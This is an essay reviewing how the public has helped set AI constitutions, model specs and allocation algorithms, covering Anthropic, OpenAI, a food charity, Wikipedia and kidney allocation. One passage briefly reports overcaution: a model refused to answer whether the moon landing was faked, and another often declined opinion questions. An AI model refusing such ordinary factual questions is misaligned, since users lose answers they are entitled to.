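The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, which they called the standard constitution, and kept everything else the same. About half the ideas appeared in both documents. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, being easy to understand and adapting to people with disabilities. It also described what the AI should do more often than what it should avoid.

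| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0 | 22 |

The Elo scores come from head-to-head comparisons in which paid raters talked to two models at once and picked the better response. The gap between the models' helpfulness scores could easily be chance. The gap in harmlessness was only just statistically significant, and means that raters would prefer the standard model about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues conclude that the two models are equivalent on this test, which slightly overstates the case. Their text calls the second measure "harmlessness", but their table labels it "harmfulness", which would reverse the result.

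The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers tested whether the models fell back on stereotypes when a question didn't include enough information to answer it. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including race and gender. The drop was especially large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. But the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, both from the same random starting point. Training several of each would have shown more reliably how much of the difference came from the principles rather than arbitrary details of training.

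The public model's answers to political survey questions were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans' views than the standard model's, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. It answered factual questions more readily. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

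Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests directly measures whether a model obeys its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows any particular principle. People who voted for a rule therefore couldn't find out whether it had worked.

This project produced two candidate models that differed because of public input, but the people who voted on the principles never compared the models or chose between them. The researchers decided where to set the cutoff, and Anthropic decided what to release. The paper does not report that the public model was ever used. For its later Claude 3 models, Anthropic added a principle from this research that encourages respect for disability rights. In its current document, *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic describes its own intentions for the model and says the document is the final authority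 on them.

### OpenAI asks about examples

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), it mentioned pilot studies with about 1,000 people. It published a fuller exercise that August in *Collective alignment*.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each person read between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, each with four possible responses. For every prompt, they ranked the responses, explained their ranking and wrote their own criteria for a good answer. Using examples avoids one weakness of the Polis exercise, in which people voted on principles without seeing what they would mean in practice. However, OpenAI chose the prompts and generated all the responses.

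To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had an AI model rank the same responses according to the document. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is hard to interpret. If OpenAI counted pairs of responses, for example, random guessing would give 50%. The model had also learned from earlier data on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that data rather than from the Model Spec.

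OpenAI then looked for changes to the document that would bring it closer to people's rankings. In one approach an AI proposed and tested changes, and in the other a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher noticed points the AI missed, such as that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI did not ask the participants afterwards whether they supported the proposals.

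OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final choice, adopting some proposals, postponing others and rejecting the rest. The company says it is less likely to change the document's highest-ranking rules. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment Model Spec update*, the participants' preferences that OpenAI did not adopt included those on tailored political content and erotica.

OpenAI explains its decision by saying that participants judged single conversations and were not asked to consider wider effects, such as the use of a chatbot for political persuasion on a huge scale. That may well be a good reason for caution, but the reviewers could have explained the concern to participants and let them rank the responses again. OpenAI would then have learned whether it had public support for its decision or whether people still wanted the content despite the risk. OpenAI says that people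 need more context and time to deliberate. In the more recent *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it says that it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

### Choosing between constitutions, and between models

Some newer studies come closer to a choice between finished candidates. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) showed 51 people two complete constitutions written by different algorithms. Participants said which they would prefer for themselves and which for governing AI across the United States. Asking both questions is useful because someone may want a blunt chatbot for personal use and a more careful one for the public. But they chose between documents, and two documents that read differently might still produce models that behave much the same.

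*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compared candidate models against the public constitution from the Anthropic project. Each model answered a set of questions, and GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, ranked the answers by how well they fitted each of the constitution's 75 clauses. This method reuses the public's work with little extra effort and could help an organisation narrow down a long list of models. However, the AI judge decided what the clauses meant in each case. The study also describes the constitution as the result of a "public, deliberative process", although the participants had only written statements and voted.

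In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose a different way to handle disagreement. They suggest that the public draft, test and revise a model's constitution over time, and mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. They focus on sovereign models, which a country develops to avoid relying on foreign companies. They argue that without its own constitution, such a model might adopt the norms of the leading developers.

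The Anthropic project left statements that divided the two groups out of the constitution. Under this proposal, such statements could stay in, labelled as disputed. Organisers could then see which subjects most need discussion. The model would still have to answer users on those subjects in the meantime, so the developer would need either a temporary rule or a group with the authority to set one.

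## Reports from systems built for use

A food charity in Pittsburgh, two editions of Wikipedia and the US network that allocates donated kidneys have each let affected people influence the goals or testing of systems built for real use. The kidney network was the only case in which a community debated several complete alternatives and saw simulations of what each would do, though a board made the final decision.

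### Models that vote on people's behalf

412 Food Rescue collects surplus food from shops, caterers and other donors, and its volunteers drive it to shelters, pantries and other non-profits. Employees called dispatchers choose who gets each donation, and on a busy day one dispatcher may handle more than 100. *WeBuildAI* (2019), by Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, reports that 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations, often because dispatchers had picked whoever was convenient. The charity wanted an algorithm that would save dispatchers time and spread the food more fairly. Spreading it more fairly can mean longer trips for volunteers, because donors tend to be in wealthier areas, far from the places with most need.

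The researchers worked for a year with 24 people: three employees of the charity, six people from donor organisations, eight from recipient organisations and seven volunteers. All but one were white. Nobody who eats the donated food took part, partly because the charity had no contact details for them, so the researchers relied on staff at the recipient organisations to represent their interests.

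Each participant built a model of their own judgement (one couple shared a model, which made 23 in all). The full process had three stages:

1. Participants looked at 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients and said which should get a donation. The recipients differed in up to eight factors, including travel time, local poverty and the weeks since their last donation. Software learned a model from the answers.
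2. Participants wrote their own scoring rule, giving points for each factor. Anyone whose views had changed could then answer another 50 to 100 questions to retrain the learned model, and 13 people did.
3. Participants compared the learned model with their rule and chose the one that represented them better.

The learned model multiplies each factor by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one person's model subtracts one point per minute of driving and adds two per percentage point of poverty. A pantry ten minutes away in an area with 15% poverty then scores 20, and a shelter 30 minutes away in an area with 40% poverty scores 50, so the model ranks the shelter higher. Because people aren't perfectly consistent, the software treats each answer as a comparison of two such scores with random noise added, and finds the weights that best fit the answers.

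In the third stage, the researchers hid which model was which. They showed participants a graph of each model and went through every test question on which the two models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Of the 15 people who reached this stage, ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule. On 50 new questions, the learned models predicted 83% of people's answers on average and the rules 78%. Many participants had trained the learned model last, so it had the advantage of reflecting their latest views.

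One man from a recipient organisation chose the rule he had written over the learned model, although the rule predicted only 76% of his answers and the model predicted 90%. He thought a policy should come from principles, and he didn't trust his own case-by-case answers. An employee of the charity found that her priorities differed between the two methods. The paired questions reminded her of daily operations, so she focused on travel time, but when she wrote rules she favoured organisations in poor areas. The values a developer recorded for her would therefore have depended on the method used. She chose the learned model because she found it more practical.

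These participants chose between finished models, and they didn't choose on accuracy alone. But each made the choice individually, with a researcher's help, and was deciding only which model represented them. Lee and colleagues call this reflection "deliberation", although it involved no discussion with other stakeholders.

### How much each vote counted

For every new donation, each person's model ranks all the eligible organisations, and a Borda count combines the rankings. With *m* organisations, a model gives *m* − 1 points to the organisation it ranks first, *m* − 2 to the second, and so on down to zero for the last. The organisation with the most points comes first.

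All but one participant thought some groups should have more influence than others. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. They reasoned that the staff knew the whole operation, while donors had no further role once the food left their premises. The researchers divided each group's votes equally among its members. Only three employees took part, so one employee's model counted as much as five recipients' models or eight donors' models.

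An invented example shows how much the weights can matter. Three organisations are eligible for a donation: one near the donor, one far away in a poor area, and one in between. Everyone within a group ranks them the same way.

| Group | Votes | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Near | Middle | Far |
| Volunteers | 19 | Near | Far | Middle |
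| Recipients | 24 | Far | Middle | Near |
| Donors | 11 | Far | Middle | Near |

The near organisation wins with 130 points, ahead of the far one with 89 and the middle one with 81. If each group had 25 votes, the far organisation would win with 125 points to the near one's 100.

Only five participants met as a group, in a one-hour workshop, and they mainly discussed the weights. The others gave their views in interviews. Lee and colleagues don't report what the five thought beforehand, so it's unclear whether the discussion changed the weights.

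### Fairer on paper

The researchers tested the combined algorithm on 1,760 donations that the charity had handled over five months in 2018. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation gets them all.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Stakeholders' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
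| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median trip | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm did better on fairness without making trips longer, but this was a simulation in which no organisation could turn down a donation. The researchers excluded organisations that were closed or couldn't take the type of food, but a real dispatcher may also have had to send food further because a nearby pantry didn't answer the phone.

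The comparison also can't show that participation produced the improvement, because the alternative was a busy dispatcher, not an algorithm that engineers had designed alone. Choosing an eligible organisation at random was even more equal, with a Gini index of 32. Yuan, Lo and colleagues (2019) used data from the same charity to develop another matching algorithm, and report that it greatly improved fairness. Their abstract doesn't mention stakeholders helping to design it. A computer that considers every organisation each time will probably spread donations more evenly whoever sets the weights. Participation is more likely to have affected the balance between need and distance.

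The staff also learned that volunteers' priorities varied. They had assumed that volunteers cared most about short trips, but some volunteers' models gave recipients' needs as much weight as travel time. One employee wondered whether she had been hearing only from the volunteers who complained. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food, though she still considered the combined algorithm fair.

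### What dispatchers use now

Lee and colleagues built their algorithm into a prototype that showed a dispatcher the top 12 organisations and how each group had ranked them, and they planned to deploy it next. The charity later adopted a simpler tool. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* describes this tool, Suggested Nonprofits, which is a feature of the software that the charity and similar organisations use. It removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then ranks the rest, moving up those that are close to the donor or haven't had a donation for a while. A dispatcher still decides which organisation gets the food.

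Food Rescue Hero credits research with Lee and a colleague for identifying the factors, but mentions no individual models and no vote. The ranking also leaves out data on food insecurity, because the regions where the software runs don't measure it consistently. In the study, the charity's staff gave most weight to travel time and the date of the last donation, while the other groups gave poverty, income and food access roughly equal importance. The deployed ranking therefore looks more like the staff's models than anyone else's, although the stated reason for the omission is a lack of data.

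The charity's lead dispatcher says the tool has helped spread donations to newer and underserved organisations. Food Rescue Hero gives no figures on this, so it's unclear how much of the simulated improvement happened in practice.

### Dutch editors rewrite the definition

In the Pittsburgh study, people disagreed about how to weigh factors that everyone could measure. Dutch Wikipedia's editors had a more basic problem when they considered a model to rate articles, because they had never agreed on what the ratings should mean. They had labels for the weakest and best articles but had argued since 2004 about the ones in between, and they didn't want to copy English Wikipedia's scale.

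Halfaker, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Meaning Cascades but Strange Ducks Swim Upstream*, describe how editors and developers worked out a scale and a model together over about a year and a half. The scale runs from A (best) to E. The developers expected the first version to be poor and used its mistakes to start a discussion.

| Version | Quality scale | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A C-class article is 3,000 to 5,000 bytes long | Learned from existing tags and article length |
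| 2 | C requires an infobox (a summary panel), and D requires a source | Same training data, but better at detecting infoboxes and sources |
| 3 | The source requirement moves from D up to C and becomes less strict | Learned partly from editors' new labels |

The developers tested the first version by posting 100 articles with their predicted ratings and inviting comments. One editor thought an article that met the length rule for C should be a D because it relied on a single report. Comments like this led to the second scale. Editors then labelled another 100 articles, with three people rating each, and disagreed about 56 of them.

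When the editors discussed those 56 articles, several said they had applied the source requirement very strictly. Some older articles had their sources in the comments attached to edits, so a good article could get a low rating. The editors agreed to move the requirement and accept more kinds of source, and the developers trained the third model on articles labelled under the new rule.

The third model learned from only 160 articles and gave the right rating 80.8% of the time, compared with about 20% for random guessing among five classes. The 80.8% measures agreement with the third scale, so it doesn't show how much the model improved on the first model, which had to match different definitions.

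Editors could also report odd ratings on a page named after a Dutch expression for things that don't belong, roughly "strange ducks in the pond". Ciell Brusse, an administrator, led weekly discussions of these reports and summarised them for the developers. Sometimes the model was wrong, sometimes it had correctly followed a flawed guideline, and sometimes the editor had misunderstood the guideline. Halfaker and colleagues think concrete examples helped because editors could argue about whether a rating was useful instead of trying to define quality in the abstract.

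The editors decided what the scale meant, the developers designed the models, and both groups agreed to put the third version into use for testing. Editors can see its ratings by switching on a gadget in their account settings. Nobody asked the community to choose between rival models. Halfaker and colleagues, who include Brusse and the developers, say people are more likely to adopt a model they helped to build, but they don't report how many editors use this one.

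### Who writes the answer key

A community that compares models on accuracy relies on whoever labelled the test data. On Wikipedia, a system called Wiki Labels normally had a single volunteer judge each edit. In *Wikibench*, Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024) built a tool that lets editors do this work together. Editors choose which edits to include, label them individually, discuss the difficult ones and agree on a main label for each. The tool also keeps the individual labels, so later users can see where people disagreed.

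Suppose two models each judge ten edits. Both are right about six of them. The other four are clumsy but well-meant edits by newcomers. Model A flags all four as damaging and Model B flags none. Outside annotators, working quickly, label three of the four as damaging. After a discussion, Wikipedia editors decide that only one is damaging.

| Source of the labels | Model A correct | Model B correct |
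|---|---|---|
| Outside annotators | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Wikipedia editors | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

B is now the better model, although neither model's answers have changed. Only the four edits on which the models disagree can affect the ranking, because relabeling any other edit changes both models' scores equally. Relabeling one of those four takes a point from one model and gives it to the other, so changing two labels is enough to reverse A's lead.

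When models are about equally accurate, a few disputed labels can decide which one ranks first. A community with little time could focus on cases where the models' predictions differ, but it would also need a random sample of cases to learn how often each model is wrong in normal use.

Kuo and colleagues cite crowdsourced datasets in which outsiders labeled harmless phrases in African American English as toxic. A filter that flags those phrases does well when tested on such data, and a community that uses the dialect discovers the false positives only after the filter is running.

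In a field study on Wikipedia, editors used Wikibench to refine the definitions of the labels, decide which edits belonged in the dataset and write a description of it. Kuo and colleagues conclude that the resulting dataset captured the community's agreement, disagreement and uncertainty. Editors' labels aren't necessarily fairer, because newcomers will still have little say in what counts as damage if experienced patrollers do most of the labelling. Better test data also lets editors show that a model is unsuitable, but doesn't give them the authority to replace it.

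Wikimedia has since moved from ORES to a newer platform, Lift Wing. Its "revert risk" models learn from past reverts to estimate how likely someone is to undo an edit. Kuo and colleagues warn that editors also undo edits for reasons other than damage, so reverts are an imperfect guide to what a community considers harmful.

Communities control some thresholds but not all. Automoderator, a Wikimedia tool, undoes edits that score above a chosen level of revert risk. The administrators of each language edition can switch it on or off and set how cautious it is. Spanish editors had to block PatruBOT to get that kind of control. Wikimedia staff have discussed a single threshold for Recent Changes, which would not let each edition choose its own.

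### Who should get a kidney

The American kidney allocation system uses a fixed formula, not a trained classifier, to rank patients for each donated kidney. Some of its rules use statistical predictions of how long a kidney will work and how long a patient will live. More than 100,000 people are waiting for a kidney, and the formula directs about 15,000 transplants a year. In *Voices in the Code*, Robinson describes how patients, surgeons, data scientists and officials rewrote the formula between 2004 and 2014.

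Lay people have long been involved in this field. In the early 1960s, a Seattle doctor had four dialysis machines and far more patients than they could treat. Doctors decided who was medically eligible, and a committee that included a minister, a housewife and a banker chose among those patients. Robinson explains in an interview, Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, that this caused a public backlash because the committee had no clear rules and reportedly favoured male breadwinners. The later debate was about a rule that applies to everybody and that outsiders can inspect.

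The rules come from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), run by the non-profit United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS). In a talk at Data & Society, a research institute, Robinson noted that patients, donors and their relatives must hold at least a quarter of the seats on the board that approves the formula. A separate organisation analyses the system and simulates proposed changes, so people on different sides of the debate could use the same figures.

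By 2003 the old formula was complicated and often wasteful. A young patient might get an old kidney and soon need another, while an old patient might get a kidney that could have lasted decades. The network considered three main replacements.

| Proposal | Who would get the kidneys | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Life years from transplant (LYFT) | Mainly the patients who would gain the most years of life | The network gave it up after objections about older patients |
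| 20/80 | The best 20% of kidneys to the patients with the longest expected survival, the rest to patients close to the donor's age | The network dropped age matching in 2011 |
| Final formula | The best 20% as in the 20/80 plan, the rest mainly by waiting time | In use since December 2014 |

*Estimating the Benefit of Transplant Over Dialysis in Candidates Over 55 Years* (Stedman, Ahearn and colleagues, 2025) defines LYFT as the difference between a patient's expected lifespan with and without a transplant. In an invented example, a 30-year-old would live 35 more years with a kidney and 15 without one, while a 65-year-old would live 12 more years with a kidney and six without one. Their LYFTs are 20 and 6, so a formula based only on LYFT would choose the younger patient. The official simulation predicted that the share of transplants going to people in their twenties would triple and the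 share going to people over 50 would fall by about half.

At a public forum in Dallas in 2007, Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, objected that the plan would penalize him for looking after himself. If he had let his kidneys fail sooner, he would have been younger when he needed a transplant and so would have ranked higher. His daughters had inherited the disease and would face the same problem.

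The 20/80 plan was meant to leave each age group's chance of getting a kidney roughly unchanged and alter only which kidneys they got. According to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), the government argued that this use of age would violate the Age Discrimination Act.

The final formula uses two scores. The Kidney Donor Profile Index predicts how long a kidney will last from ten facts about the donor, such as age and history of diabetes. The American Society of Nephrology's *Improvements to the Kidney Allocation System* explains that a kidney with an index of 20% will probably outlast 80% of the others. The second score, Estimated Post-Transplant Survival, uses four facts about the patient. Jessica N., writing for an organisation of dialysis patients, lists them as age, time on dialysis, diabetes and any previous organ transplant. A patient's age still counts, but mainly for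 the best fifth of the kidneys.

The new formula also counts a patient's waiting time from when they first needed dialysis. The old one counted from when a doctor put them on the list, which favoured people with good access to health care. Robinson reports that the gap between racial groups in the chance of getting a transplant narrowed greatly after the change.

### How much the debate achieved

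Robinson's talk gives the impression that Grawe's speech ended the LYFT proposal, but the official records suggest a slower process. A request for comments from OPTN/UNOS (2008) still included LYFT as one of three parts of a proposed score, and a timeline from UNOS (2013) lists it as a main topic of a second forum in 2009. LYFT also had critics besides patients. Writing for the American Society of Transplant Surgeons, Freeman, Matas and colleagues said in *Moving kidney allocation forward* that LYFT raised many questions. The committee might have abandoned it on the surgeons' advice even if there had been no public forum.

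The meetings probably still mattered. The simulation clearly showed the effect on older patients, and people who would be affected explained why they found it unfair. In *The Kidney Allocation System*, Friedewald (2013), who chaired the kidney committee, says it used recommendations from both forums in later versions. Discussion probably helped to rule out the formula that would have saved the most years of life, but the law did more than discussion to end age matching.

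The public had less influence by the last stage. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) was open for comment for 12 weeks, and OPTN/UNOS's *Interim Report to the Board of Directors* (2013) counted 225 responses, 121 of them (54%) in favour. Some people objected that sharing lower-quality kidneys over a wider area could cause delays and lead hospitals to discard more of them. UNOS (2013) recorded the objections in slides for its board and said it had not changed the proposal.

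Robinson argues that debate creates opinions as well as revealing them, and that over ten years the participants came to accept a compromise. He avoids calling this a consensus, and says people were "sort of worn down" until they could live with the result. Nobody recorded the participants' private preferences at the start and end, so it's hard to tell persuasion from exhaustion, or from people giving up and leaving.

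The Americans were also debating a different question from the one put to the English jurors, who mostly chose the most accurate system for matching kidneys. An accuracy rate is meaningful only if there is a correct match. The Americans were arguing about what makes a match correct, and they couldn't have settled how much survival should count by predicting it more accurately.

Robinson found hardly any discussion of geography in thousands of pages of records from the decade of debate, although it was a large source of unfairness. The old system offered organs first within fixed geographic zones, and median waiting times in some groups of states were more than twice as long as in others. The problem was publicly known. American Medical News (2005) reported that speakers at a hearing had asked for a national system to shorten waits on the coasts, and that others had replied that regions with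 many donors would end up subsidising the rest.

In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New York patient who urgently needed a lung, sued over the zones. A suitable lung from nearby New Jersey could have gone to a less urgent patient there. Within days, under legal pressure, the network replaced the zones for lungs with circles around the donor's hospital. OPTN's *Eliminate the Use of DSA and Region from Kidney Allocation Policy* (2019) proposed a similar change for kidneys.

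## Reviews of how often participation reaches the choice of model

The food charity, the Dutch editors and the kidney network are unusual, because most projects that call themselves participatory ask people about a system's screens and controls and leave the model to its developers. In their 2023 review of 80 such projects, Delgado and colleagues found only eight that let people give input on the model itself.

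### Eight projects out of eighty

Delgado and colleagues searched a large library of computing research and the proceedings of the main AI conferences. They first searched for terms such as "participatory design" and "co-design" alongside "AI" or "machine learning", then added words such as "deliberation" and "value-sensitive". They kept papers that described using participatory techniques to design an AI system, and dropped those that only argued for or against participation.

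Two of the researchers then coded each paper on why people took part, what they could influence, who they were and how they took part. They graded the answers on a scale of four modes. The last column here applies the scale to the invented encyclopedia.

| Mode | What people do | In choosing a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | State their preferences | Editors answer a survey about which errors bother them |
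| Include | Deliberate about options that others have defined | Editors discuss three thresholds that a developer picked |
| Collaborate | Help create the options | Editors add thresholds of their own to the list |
| Own | Shape the procedure and decide the outcome | Editors decide how to choose, and which threshold runs |

Deliberation over a fixed list of models is therefore only the second of the four modes. The Wikipedia workshops came closer to the third, because participants chose the models on the list.

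| What the projects did | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Let people help shape the user interface | 80 |
| Aimed to fit the system to people's preferences and values | 52 |
| Worked with the same people more than once | 18 |
| Took input on the type of model, its features, its training objective or its thresholds | 8 |
| Involved people in order to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Involved community stakeholders from start to finish | 3 |
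| Let people rule out AI | 0 |

The 10% figure for models is the share of projects that accepted input. A project could qualify by asking people which features seemed fair and then choosing the model without them. The share of projects in which a community picked the model may be much lower.

The zero in the last row is weak evidence that communities rarely turn AI down. Delgado and colleagues searched for AI projects, and a community that rejects AI seldom produces a paper about designing an AI system. Communities sometimes refuse, as the Spanish editors did when they stopped PatruBOT.

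The way most projects involved participants was also poorly suited to deliberation. Of the 68 projects that asked about preferences or values, 57 asked only once, so they had little chance to find out whether anyone had reconsidered. In 74 of the 80 projects, the leaders decided who took part, an approach that one interviewee from industry described as "just talk to some of your friends".

The 80 papers are not a random sample, and Delgado and colleagues accept that they may have missed work in other journals, reports from policy institutes and projects that used different vocabulary. Even if the sample were random, the true share with input on the model could plausibly be from 5% to 19%. The figure also describes only projects that claim to be participatory. The share among all AI projects must be far smaller, unless developers who never mention participation are practising it.

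### A ladder and an atlas

Corbett, Denton and Erete (2023), in *Power and Public Participation in AI*, similarly found that most recent work on participation in AI informs or consults people, and that little of it makes them partners or hands them control. They used the eight-rung "ladder of citizen participation" that Sherry Arnstein, who worked on public planning, described in 1969. As *The Right to AI* (2025) explains, the lowest rungs are manipulation and "therapy", which try to educate or cure people without giving them influence. Informing, consultation and placation come next, and Arnstein regarded them as tokenism. Partnership and citizen control are near the top.

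The ladder puts more weight on who has the final say. An evening spent discussing thresholds is consultation if the organisation can ignore the result, however good the discussion. It could count as partnership if the organisation has agreed in advance to use the group's choice.

The two reviews support each other, but they appeared at the same conference and cover the same young field, so they may well include some of the same papers. Corbett and colleagues also found that the wording of papers often hides how much power participants had. "We designed the model with the community" could describe a binding vote or a questionnaire. Anyone coding such a paper has to guess, so the categories in both reviews are less precise than they look.

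A newer survey, *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), presents a public atlas of 131 projects, drawn from an earlier collection of 95 and further searches. It records the stages at which people took part, and a project could count at several. Participation was most common in formulating the problem (85 projects), governance (72) and evaluation (57). It was much rarer in training a model (16) and in model development (9). Between 16 and 25 projects (12% to 19%) involved people in training or model development, depending on how many did both.

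The atlas and the earlier review appear to contradict each other on problem formulation. People helped define the problem in 65% of Mushkani's projects, but only 10% of the projects in Delgado and colleagues' review involved people in order to shape a system's scope and purpose. This is probably because Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, and concentrated on public, civic and humanitarian work. Even among these projects, few involved people in building the model.

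However, none of the stages corresponds exactly to choosing a model. If a community compared three finished models and picked one, a coder might well classify that as evaluation. Some of the 57 evaluation projects could therefore include such a choice, but the published totals don't show how many. Mushkani also warns that the numbers describe the atlas, not the whole field. The searches were mainly in English and German, and half the projects are in North America or Europe.

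### Workers who chose the table but not the model

*Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed example of where participation can stop. Quality inspectors at the LEGO Group measure parts to catch production errors, and they change jobs so often that they have little time to learn each task. Researchers visited the workplace, interviewed inspectors and held workshops before choosing a technology. They learned that nearly symmetrical parts caused most of the mistakes. When the researchers demonstrated augmented-reality glasses, the inspectors rejected them and steered the design towards a display built into the table.

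The system uses a neural network to recognise each part and its position on video, then shows arrows where the inspector should measure. The researchers chose the AI methods on their own. Elmqvist and colleagues describe the project's democratic scope as shallow, and no long-term evaluation followed.

There is a case for dividing the work this way, because nobody could learn to tell thousands of nearly identical parts apart. The network replaced looking parts up in a manual, not a skilled craft, so the inspectors may not have cared how it worked, but they might have cared about its mistakes. Suppose one network gave an answer for every part and sometimes pointed to the wrong place, while another gave no answer in doubtful cases, so that the inspector had to go back to the manual. The inspectors would have been well placed to judge which was worse, without knowing anything about neural networks.

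In the remaining cases, people had other kinds of influence. Danish high-school students labelled sentences from Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales, and their labels were used to train language models for their own classes. Wikipedia editors worked on Wikinsert, a tool that highlights sentences where a link might belong. Their discussions with the researchers led to a tool that makes suggestions instead of edits, and each editor can adjust its threshold.

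A weather-forecasting company held workshops with farmers and gave one a seat on its advisory board. The company's maps showed probabilities, which farmers tended to trust less than the sharp radar images they were used to, so it redesigned the maps while staying faithful to the model's output. It also had to choose between one general model and several specialised ones, since farmers plan 8 to 12 hours ahead and motor-racing teams want minute-by-minute forecasts for the next three hours. Elmqvist and colleagues describe no role for the farmers in this choice of model. The company did credit participation with correcting its tendency to focus on accuracy alone.

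Elmqvist and colleagues picked cases that at least one of them knew personally, and they openly favour participatory design. The cases illustrate well where technical decisions get made, but they can't show how often researchers make those decisions alone.

### Why the model is hard to open up

For *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) interviewed 18 people who organise participation and turn its results into something developers can use. They looked for projects that other researchers admired as collaborative. Even so, most interviewees said model development was the hardest stage to open to participants, and only eight of the 18 projects had a model as their main product.

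Participants' input can be hard to use because they talk about problems in their lives, while a classifier learns from examples sorted into fixed categories. Some participants became frustrated when organisers narrowed the conversation to those categories. Similarly, somebody would have had to turn the English Wikipedia editor's concern about terms from Tamil Nadu into new features or training examples.

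Interviewees also lacked dependable tools for involving people in model development, and some doubted that it was worth the effort. "Once you have labelled data, you are most of the way there," one said. But labelled data may leave more choices open than this interviewee suggested, because different models can fit the same data about equally well (model multiplicity), and even a classifier trained on perfect labels needs a threshold.

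Several interviewees preferred to involve people in evaluation, because developers can quickly revise a model in response to comments. This can give participants nearly as much influence as choosing from a list of candidate models, provided they see which errors affect whom and can reject the result. In some projects in Africa, Asia and Latin America, local experts tested a single model and could decide whether it improved on the existing system and was ready for use, but they had no other candidate models to choose from.

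Delgado and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners from their 80 projects, who repeatedly mentioned time and money. Company staff had to fit participation to targets set by senior managers. Academics needed quick publications and often worked in semester-long blocks. One had started a project of several years hoping that funding would come later. Lack of time also led some editors to drop out of the Wikipedia workshops. This is a bigger problem for deliberation than for a survey, because several people have to be free at once.

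Technical language is another obstacle. Interviewees described participants as having no idea how the technology worked, or as "bad at coming up with mental models of what they value". Many teams therefore used user researchers as go-betweens. One interviewee said these colleagues talked to participants a lot, but "I hardly got to talk to them at all". A go-between can explain error rates in plain words but may not know that a different version of the model would make different errors, and the developer who does know is not present to offer that version.

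Companies also have commercial reasons to keep control. Sloane and colleagues point to worries about intellectual property and to the expectation that a software product can spread to new markets without costs rising to match. Consulting each new community conflicts with that expectation. Cooper and Zafiroglu cite *Going public* (2023), a study of commercial AI labs, for the concern that companies have too little incentive to share power and reveal too little about what they do.

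Companies' control over information can also limit a community's choice. For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024) interviewed 19 legal experts and members of civil society organisations about model cards and similar documents. Some worried that companies would publish them for their most admirable models and not for the riskiest ones. A community that relies on these documents could compare its options carefully without learning about the model most likely to harm it.

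The scale of the newest systems also makes participation harder. Elmqvist and colleagues note that training a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others adapt, can cost more than a billion dollars. They see no way for a community to take part in that training, so they focus on how people can shape the systems built on these models.

Finally, Delgado and colleagues found that participation mostly took place after the system's scope and purpose were fixed, and that participants could often discuss only how to deploy it, not whether to. Organisers have good reason to show people a working model early, since few can imagine one in the abstract. But Cooper and Zafiroglu cite the objection that starting with a demonstration may close off the option of not using machine learning.

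Late involvement makes it hard to change a model's features or training data, but it may still be possible to change the threshold. Not all of the 80 projects involved a classifier, so the review can't show how many missed this opportunity. But the review counted input on thresholds as input on the model, and only eight projects had any such input, so the difficulty of late changes is unlikely to fully explain why the number is so low.

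### Participation washing

Sloane and colleagues argue that an organisation can engage in "participation washing", using people's involvement to make a project look democratic while keeping all the power. They compare this with international development schemes that manufactured the consent of local communities. *Power to the People?* (2022) quotes an earlier expression of the same suspicion, a French poster from May 1968 that conjugates "to participate" from "I participate" onwards but ends with "they profit".

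Sloane and colleagues describe three forms of participation in machine learning:

- Participation as work includes labelling images, solving the puzzles that websites use to block bots, and clicking on links that later train a model. People often do this without pay or without knowing it.
- Participation as consultation means short projects in which designers ask for opinions.
- Participation as justice means long partnerships that try to deal with the causes of harm, for example by giving people a way to seek redress.

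A meeting about candidate models is usually consultation. It becomes participation-washing if, for example, an encyclopedia's managers offer only thresholds that suit them, then respond to a newcomer's complaint about a wrongly flagged edit by saying that the community chose the threshold.

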